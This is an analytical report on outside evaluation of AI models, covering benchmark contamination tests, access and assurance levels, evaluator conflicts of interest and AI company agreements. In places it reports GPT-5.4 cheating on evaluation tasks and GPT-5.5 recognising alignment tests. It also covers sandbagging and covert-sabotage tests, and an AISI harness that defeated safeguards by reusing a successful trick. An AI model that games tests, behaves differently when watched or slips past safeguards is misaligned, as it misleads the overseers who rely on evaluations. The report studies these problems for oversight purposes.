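A question is clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. With 34 of 40 strings found, η is 85% and the question is dirty. A question could pass as clean if the training data contains only a paraphrase or translation of it. Stricter matching gives lower counts. Anand searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for passages from MATH-500 and found 15-word passages for 53% of the problems long enough to supply one, and 25-word passages for 35%.

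A contamination statement should give the matching rule, the datasets searched, the IDs of the matching questions, and the score with and without those questions. It should also say whether the search covered parent models and text generated by other models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 models and found that developers had reported overlap for only nine. They had released the training data for four of these and published overlap statistics and their method for the other five.

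### What the existing formats record

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. The software industry uses these inventories to find every program that contains a faulty component, which is the same kind of search as the one above. Two of the main formats for them now cover AI.

SPDX (2024), the open standard System Package Data Exchange, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. A model's entry must include a name, version, supplier, release date and download location. A description of its training is optional, and SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* defines it as free text, which software can't search reliably. The links between entries are more useful. SPDX's *RelationshipType* includes "trainedOn", "testedOn" and "descendantOf", along with "hasInput" and "hasOutput" for processing steps, so it can represent the whole graph in the table. But a "trainedOn" link to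 a corpus and a "testedOn" link to a benchmark don't show whether the corpus contains any of the benchmark's questions.

CycloneDX, a standard published by Ecma International, puts more in the model's own entry. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose entry names an ancestor, links to a training dataset and reports a word error rate of 3.2% with a confidence interval. The example also shows that a well-organized file can omit essential information. It gives the error rate for "General English" without naming the test, and it gives the dataset's version only as "SNAPSHOT".

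Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a single dataset's files and their checksums, the fields in each record, and any split into training and test sets. It would suit the dataset points in the graph but does not cover the models.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training. It must name large public datasets and the web domains that make up the top 10% by volume of scraped content, with a lower threshold for small companies. Providers report the total amount of data only as one of three broad ranges, and they don't have to disclose individual works or the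 exact mix of data.

| Format | Finest detail on training data | Missing for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Each dataset, with optional hashes and notes on processing | Overlap with the test |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Each dataset, by reference | Overlap; in the published example, the test behind the metric |
| Croissant | Files and record fields of one dataset | Which models used the dataset |
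| EU template | Large public datasets and top web domains | Individual questions, exact mix, overlap |

A developer could combine the first and third formats to describe the graph, but would still have to add the contamination statement. The EU summary is too coarse to show whether a forum post with a test question was in the data. It is most useful to evaluators for tracing ancestry, because a company that modifies a model must name the parent, and a provider that trains on synthetic data must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced it. Readers can then go from one summary to the next, if the next one exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries after an exhaustive search in January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office's power to enforce the publication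 requirement was due to begin on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so for now readers will often reach an older parent that has no summary.

### Private questions and new variants

An evaluator who can't see the training data can use questions that the developer is unlikely to have. ISED proposes that test makers withhold part of each test as a control. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. The control has to be large, because with 500 public questions and 100 private ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, and a six-point inflation would usually go unnoticed. ISED argues for withholding a large proportion, since developers can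 train on synthetic questions modelled on the released ones, but it considers the right amount an open question.

Running private test questions through a developer's API sends them to the developer's servers, so they may not stay private. Test makers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the test out of their training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and people who copy a question elsewhere may omit it.

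Newly written variants avoid the exact wording of the leaked questions, but they may differ in difficulty. If a model scores ten points lower on the new versions, either it had memorised the old ones or the new ones are harder. Testing models that have seen neither version can separate the two explanations, as in the clean-subset calculation.

### Contamination tests and their error rates

Statistical tests look for traces of exposure in a model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these tests on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

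LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model predicts texts suspected of being in its training data better than similar texts it was not trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the second set of texts with imitations generated by a small model. CoDeC places another question from the same test before each question and counts how often this lowers the model's confidence, on the theory that examples help less with material the model was trained on.

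One experiment tested three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a text collection. It used 32 pairings of a Pythia model with a collection, and in half of them the model had trained on that collection. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 cases, Post-Hoc in 12, and CoDeC, which flagged every case, in 16. LLM Dataset Inference did well because it had a good set of unseen texts for comparison. When the comparison texts differ from the collection in style or subject, the method can wrongly flag the collection as training data. An evaluator who can't see the training data will often struggle to find texts that are both similar and certainly unseen.

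A simpler test gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it can supply the rest. Anand measured false alarms with seven open models on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The models completed none of the problems exactly when shown 60% of the text, but 8.6% when shown 80%. At 80%, the rate was 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than all seven models. Many of these problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. Anand recommends showing at most 60% and discounting completions that models from other families can also produce. On MATH-500, this discount and a looser matching rule reduced the share of problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left at most 1.6% flagged for models from the other families.

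The completion test can also miss contamination. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose parent could complete more than half of MATH-500, completed only 2.6% exactly. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from earlier exposure to the problems even though it can no longer reproduce most of them, but Anand does not claim this is proven.

"No evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the test was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how many questions a test needs to catch contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

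*n* ≈ (2.49 / (α*e*))²

Here α is the share of questions the model has seen, and *e* is the difference in average detector score between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. In the invented case α is 0.2. If *e* is 0.5, the evaluator needs about 620 questions, more than the test contains. If the model had seen only 5% of the questions, the evaluator would need about 9,900. Both figures double if the evaluator has to estimate the normal score from an equal number of unseen questions.

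The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that the sample sizes it gave failed in all nine valid setups they tried, and they recommend simulating the planned test instead. They also added 200 reading-comprehension questions to the training data of a small model. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one and scrambled versions the weakest, while an apparent trace from answers alone was drift in the baseline. Anyone reporting a negative finding should also give the smallest share of seen questions, and the kind of copying, that the test could have detected.

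### NIST's tests on blind data

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task for each. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. It is due to grow towards hundreds of tasks over four phases, with no fixed schedule.

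The first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. NIST's *AITE FAQ* cautions against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. The design deals well with leaked questions, but a developer could still train on similar material or use repeated submissions to tune a model to the published scores. NIST also plans to identify each model by name, which may not show which version it tested.

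### Why developers keep training data secret

Developers' main argument against disclosure is that the choice and mixture of data help make one model better than another, and a rival could copy them. The European Commission accepted much of this argument, which is why its template doesn't ask for the mixture and requires little about licensed data. Developers also have a legal reason for caution, since a detailed list of sources would help copyright holders build a case against them.

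Both are serious arguments against publishing the data, but they are much weaker against publishing its overlap with test questions. An evaluator needs to know which of 500 known questions matched the training data, and that reveals almost nothing about the mixture or copyrighted books. For five models in the 2024 survey, developers had already published overlap statistics without opening their training data. Zhang and colleagues obtained new information about three more by contacting the developers, so at least some of their earlier silence had little to do with trade secrets.

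Outsiders can't check the developer's count, and a narrow matching rule would keep it low. The evaluator could test the search by mixing the 500 questions with passages from famous web pages that almost any training corpus contains. If the developer reported no match for those passages, the search would be faulty. This test would catch a careless developer, but a dishonest one could report the matches for the famous passages and omit those for the questions.

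## What the evaluator could see, and how much assurance that gives

A developer may keep several things from an outside evaluator, including training data. The assurance record should state what the evaluator could examine, such as the model's internal workings or the developer's own test logs, so readers can judge which conclusions the evidence supports.

### The audit card template

An audit card is a structured summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. Staufer and colleagues built their 2025 template from 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and refined it through interviews with experts. It has six features, four of which belong in the assurance record:

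| Feature | What the evaluator states | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise, accreditation and track record, anonymised if necessary | Assurance |
| What | Whether the test covers the model alone or with its scaffold, whether it measures abilities or tendencies, the intended use, and when the findings expire | Mostly result |
| How | The procedure, why the test is a fair measure of the goal, and how to interpret the scores | Result |
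| Access and resources | How much of the system was open to inspection, with or without safeguards, and the compute, time and funding available | Assurance |
| Integrity | How the evaluator got the job and who paid | Assurance |
| Review and communication | Any independent review, contact details, a route for corrections, a plain summary and definitions | Assurance |

For every feature, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their findings. In the invented case, the outside evaluator tested the model with its safeguards on because it wanted to estimate typical use. The evaluator assumed that ordinary customers get the same safeguards. The limitation is that the 61% result may understate what the model can do.

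Like STREAM, the template measures only how fully evaluators report. An evaluator who states that nobody reviewed the methods, and explains why, gets full marks for review.

### The access statement

"Access and resources" covers too much for a single entry. One evaluator might have months with a model but no view of its reasoning, while another has full access for four days. An access statement divides the feature into ten fields, which the outside evaluator in the invented case might fill in like this:

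| Field | Why it matters | Evaluator's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint supplied | The tested version may differ from the released one | None; public API only |
| Safeguards | With them on, a refusal can look like inability | On; no permission to switch them off |
| Visible reasoning | It can reveal cheating or recognition of the test | None |
| Internal states | They can reveal abilities that the answers don't show | None |
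| Training information | It helps in judging contamination | Public documents only |
| Logs | They show how the developer got its own score | Developer's per-item file for the published run; no logs of other runs |
| Staff interviews | Practice may differ from the documents | None |
| Time | Short tests find only obvious problems | Ten working days, two of them for the scored run |
| Compute | It limits attempts and elicitation | $400 of API use, enough for practice prompts and one scored run |
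| Requests refused | They show which gaps the developer chose to leave | Asked for safeguards off (refused) and a dated snapshot (none offered) |

According to the logs entry, the evaluator couldn't rule out a developer publishing the best of five runs. Without the last field, a reader couldn't tell whether the evaluator never asked for something or the developer refused it. METR's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI is a real example of a narrowed request. It covers one large run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted by Mowshowitz that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour.

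Some evaluators already favour this kind of disclosure. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on evaluators working inside AI companies to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access.

A case in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how much an evaluator's access can affect its conclusion. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, which showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers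 would have missed this reason for caution.

The other case concerns logs and the time to read them. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it appeared to have solved, and no longer counting those tasks as successes reduced the estimate to about six hours.

### What more time and compute can change

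NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, after reducing the scope of its assessment. The two parties had agreed on five. Under AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that companies often give outsiders only 10 to 14 days' notice.

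In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or rerun failed tests. They tend to rely on existing benchmarks and basic prompting, which can reveal obvious problems but may miss abilities that take more effort to bring out.

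The compute budget can have a similar effect. When AISI, the British institute, raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. As OpenAI's guide points out, such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability. The guide also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure it. If an attack works 2% of the time and costs $50 per attempt, a success costs about $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

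### What a clean result rules out

Time and compute also limit the number of trials. Suppose a model fails at a rate *p*, for instance by helping with requests it should refuse. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*. A hypothetical team that can run and check 15 trials a day would get these bounds if it found no failures:

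| Trials | Working days | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 20 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 0.10% |

In the four days SecureBio had, this team couldn't rule out a failure rate of almost 5%. In 20 days, it could rule out a rate above about 1%. Even 1% may be too high for a widely used product, since a model that received a million such requests a day could still fail on almost 10,000 of them.

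The bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. If all 300 requests were single questions in English, a clean result would be weak evidence about long conversations or other languages. Attackers also search for wording that works rather than choosing requests at random, and can then reuse it, so their success rate may be much higher than the average in a test.

The bound also assumes independent trials and an accurate grader. If the grader misses half the failures, 300 apparently clean trials give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

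### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". This is their interpretation of the code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. Each level includes everything in the level below it:

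| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | API queries, several checkpoints, versions without refusal training, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Internal states, fine-tuning towards custom goals, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, list of safeguards, developer's statements about its own tests | Tool configurations, run settings, detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
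| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

With AL1, an evaluator can test a version without refusal training to rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. In the invented case, this would show how many of the 14 refused questions the model could have answered. The evaluator can also find obvious weaknesses, but can't confidently rule out abilities that need more elaborate elicitation. Methods that rely only on inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

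AL2 lets an evaluator check whether fine-tuning brings out abilities that safety training has suppressed. If a serious attempt fails, a customer with fine-tuning access is less likely to succeed. Token probabilities can also replace a large number of trials. Suppose a failure means choosing option B in a multiple-choice question. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, but an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the rate from a single request. Token probabilities are less useful for long answers, because the same harmful advice can be worded in many ways.

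With AL3, evaluators can examine the model's internal states for signs of hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance, which would help them rule out problems that never appeared in its answers. The evidence for the value of AL3 comes mainly from open models, because outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but even full access wouldn't prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

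The time requirements are the weakest part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as allowing longer evaluations than AL1, yet they set the same minimum for both. Evaluators need extra time to use extra access, so AL2 should have a higher minimum. A longer test before release also gives the developer more time to change the model before the test ends.

Deeper access also creates security risks for developers. People can use token probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture, and an evaluator's fine-tuning data could help criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider the leading companies clearly able to provide AL2. That seems reasonable, since developers have offered most of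 its components before, though not necessarily together.

### Access compared with assurance

Access determines what an evaluator can examine, and assurance is how much confidence the completed evaluation justifies. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) draws this distinction in its title and discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations.

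Good access makes an evaluator's failure to find dangerous abilities more informative. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, an older forum post, recommends giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have. If the evaluators still can't bring out a dangerous ability, users are less likely to manage it.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there's a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. A test through the public API would find the ability 30% of the time if it were there, and a test with deeper access would find it 90% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. After a clean result from the API test, the chance that the model has the ability is

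(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15%.

After a clean result from the deeper test, it is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

But if an evaluator with deeper access runs only the API test, the answer is still 15%. The assurance record should therefore show which kinds of access the evaluator used as well as which the developer granted. It should also include evidence that the method can find the problem, such as how often the same test detected the ability in a model known to have it.

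### AI Assurance Levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scheme from January 2026, grade how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a whole AI company. They apply to companies rather than single products because checking one product can miss serious risks elsewhere. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its employees use a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

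| Level | Scope | Evidence | Duration and rough cost | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and related decisions | API access to several versions, visible reasoning, some internal documents and staff interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Partial access to internal states, sampled logs, interviews across departments, reruns of some company tests | Months; $1 million or more | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
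| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Full access to models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Research and pilots |
| AAL-4, very high | All activities, even if the company is trying to deceive auditors | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Research and pilots; possibly international agreements later |

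The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they would largely accept the developer's account of how it got the 68% in the invented case. At AAL-2, they would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and check that the models they examined match the ones in use. If the sample included the 500-question test, they could discover that the score came from an older checkpoint or from the best of several runs. They might still miss a problem outside the sample or a determined attempt to conceal one.

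At AAL-3, auditors could detect most concealment, including large training runs that the company had not disclosed, but they would still assume that their monitoring tools worked as intended. AAL-4 is for situations where auditors cannot safely make that assumption, such as a treaty between rival governments. Its methods include taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. The full level was not feasible when the scheme appeared.

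A high level means that auditors are highly confident in their conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels don't correspond exactly to the access levels proposed for the EU code, despite the similar abbreviations. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates token probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues class logits as deeper access than AL1 provides.

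The outside evaluator in the invented case used only the public API, so it doesn't reach AAL-1. The 61% may still be correct, but the evaluation supports a claim about one score on one test and almost no claim about the company.

### Where the comparison with financial auditing fails

Financial auditing has a similar scale. In a review, which provides limited assurance, accountants mainly question managers and look for unusual figures, then report whether anything they noticed suggests the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit, which provides reasonable assurance (high but not absolute), they test the underlying records, confirm balances with banks and customers, and state whether, in their opinion, the accounts are fair.

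AAL-1 is close to a review. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. AAL-2 is closer to an audit, because its conclusions depend mainly on evidence the auditors gathered themselves.

The comparison with financial auditing fails first on sampling. An accountant can draw a random sample from a complete list of the year's transactions, so finding no errors in the sample puts a statistical upper limit on the error rate for the whole list. An evaluator can't sample this way because nobody can list all the situations a model will encounter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

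Accountants also have detailed standards for what counts as a correct financial statement, and they can express most errors in money. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for a safe model and no common unit for comparing a leaked password with dangerous biological advice. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

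Financial accounts also describe a year that has already ended, whereas a developer can change a model's filters or system prompt the day after an audit. And a model, unlike a ledger, may behave differently when it is being examined, which even a very large sample wouldn't correct for. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching.

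### What OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum expect from outside evaluators

OpenAI's guide, which it published in May 2026, recommends that an evaluation report begin with the claim it is meant to support. Different claims need different setups:

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance |
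| Safeguards withstand a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by an adversary with defined resources |

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with a custom attack harness that it built using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness kept a successful trick in place from step to step and applied it to a set of malicious cyber requests from OpenAI. This produced prohibited content across the whole set. If AISI had tried only simple prompts and found no prohibited content, that result would have supported a much narrower claim about the safeguards.

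OpenAI also recommends reporting the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and any checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance, all of which could distort the score. It says reports should explain how confirmed cases affected the score. This is good advice, but nearly all of it concerns the result record. The list omits how long the evaluator had the model, what the developer refused to provide and what interests the evaluator had. The guide also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned tendencies.

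OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex. This reduces the risk that a poor harness will hide an ability, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the outside test. Evaluators can limit that influence by also running the test in their own harness and reporting both results.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, describes three functions that outside assessors can serve in its 2025 report. To confirm a developer's work, they rerun its tests, review its methods or examine its whole argument for safety. To test robustness, they use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. To supplement the developer's internal work, they add expertise or staff. Supplementing can improve a developer's test, but it isn't an independent check of that test.

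The outside evaluator in the invented case reran the developer's test, which is a form of confirmation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, confirmation may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The evaluator had neither, so the seven-point gap alone doesn't show that the developer's score was wrong. Document reviews have a different weakness, since documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work.

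The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. Charnock and colleagues see more value in wide access because it can expose blind spots in the developer's own tests. Developers have good reasons to protect secrets, but "necessary" is hard to judge in advance. An evaluator can't know whether a transcript would change their conclusion until they read it, and a developer may not recognise its own blind spot. A better default would be to let evaluators read relevant material under confidentiality agreements and to record any request the developer refuses.

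### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four measures for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

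1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that the measures could become law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that how to address the risks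 was "still under discussion".

The pledge still marks a change in the US government's position. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had been sceptical of the groups best placed to do this work, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". But general support for outside assessment doesn't ensure that it will be done well. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

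The third measure also allows weak assessments. An auditor could correctly report that a filter blocks every request it was designed to block, even if its designers had overlooked a dangerous kind of request. The four measures don't set a minimum for access, time or assurance, so a company could claim to have met the pledge with either a brief check or a continuous audit.

In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with the four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems as well as checkpoints, and may talk to the staff responsible. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

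Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developer: that training didn't encourage this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Such specific claims make it easier to tell what finding no problems would and wouldn't establish.

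The access is still narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. Transluce's first assessment will last just six weeks. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although the accord's third measure calls for an outside check on whether a company's controls are working.

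## Who the evaluator is, who pays, and who controls the report

An evaluator with full access and plenty of time may still have reasons to be lenient or harsh towards a developer. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, defines a conflict of interest for its own staff as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and official responsibilities. Organisations can have them too. A conflict gives readers a reason to examine the evaluator's choices more closely, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

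### How each interest could bias a report

| Interest | Possible bias | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders gain from good findings about their company and bad ones about its rivals | Stakes in the developer or its competitors held by the evaluator, its owners, project staff and their relatives |
| Fees | The evaluator may soften findings to win the next contract | Payer, amount, share of the evaluator's income, any link to the outcome |
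| Free model access | Credits are worth money, and the developer can stop them | Value, and whether they cover other work too |
| Past employment | Loyalty, a grudge or unsold shares | Employer, role and leaving date |
| Prospective employment | Staff may want to please a future employer | Applications, talks and offers |
| Donors' holdings | Donors may prefer findings that protect their investments | Main donors and their known stakes |
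| Authorship of the test | Authors want their test to look sound and important | Who wrote it, paid for it, owns it and has seen the answers |
| Future access | A critical evaluator may not get another invitation | Earlier and planned work with the developer |

Fees are the most familiar conflict of interest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They add a problem specific to new industries, which is that evaluators recruit from AI companies, and people who leave those companies often can't sell their shares for some time.

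Evaluators have different funding policies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its policy, which is to charge a market rate and refuse any fee that depends on the outcome. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

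Donations reduce an evaluator's need for fees, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But evaluators still depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that work with nonpublic models and free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Evaluators on friendly terms with AI companies do publish unwelcome findings. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and says it looks forward to more work with AI companies. It also reports that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the survey evidence was weak. Readers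 can't tell from these cases how many other findings evaluators softened or left out.

### Evidence from drug trials

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks readers how far they would trust evaluators with similar ties to the oil, tobacco or drug industries. The best figures on the effects of company funding come from drug research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. The figures on harms were too uncertain to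 show a difference.

Poor technique did not explain the difference, because the company-funded studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). However, their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found that in 90% of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on who paid. Heres and colleagues pointed to choices of dose, patients and wording as possible causes.

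An AI developer that compares its model with a rival's makes similar choices about settings and tests. A complete result record would show the settings, but not the other comparisons the developer ran and dropped.

The figure of 1.27 is not an estimate of the bias in AI evaluation. Drug companies may fund more trials of treatments they already expect to work, which would explain part of the difference without any distortion of the results. A company that sponsors a trial of its own drug is also closer to a developer testing its own model than to an outside evaluator such as METR or SecureBio. Koivula and Tlaie's comparison with auditors fits outside evaluation better. They report that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management.

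### FrontierMath: paying for the test

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath shows that a developer can have a stake in a test that another organisation wrote. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

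Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Epoch soon published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and answers, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly.

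Disclosing OpenAI's ownership let readers take it into account, but OpenAI still had the answers. Withholding 50 solutions removed some of that advantage and gave Epoch a way to look for signs that a model had been trained on the rest. This check is weak because so few solutions were withheld. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both groups, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on the 250 problems and the 50 would be about 13 percentage points.

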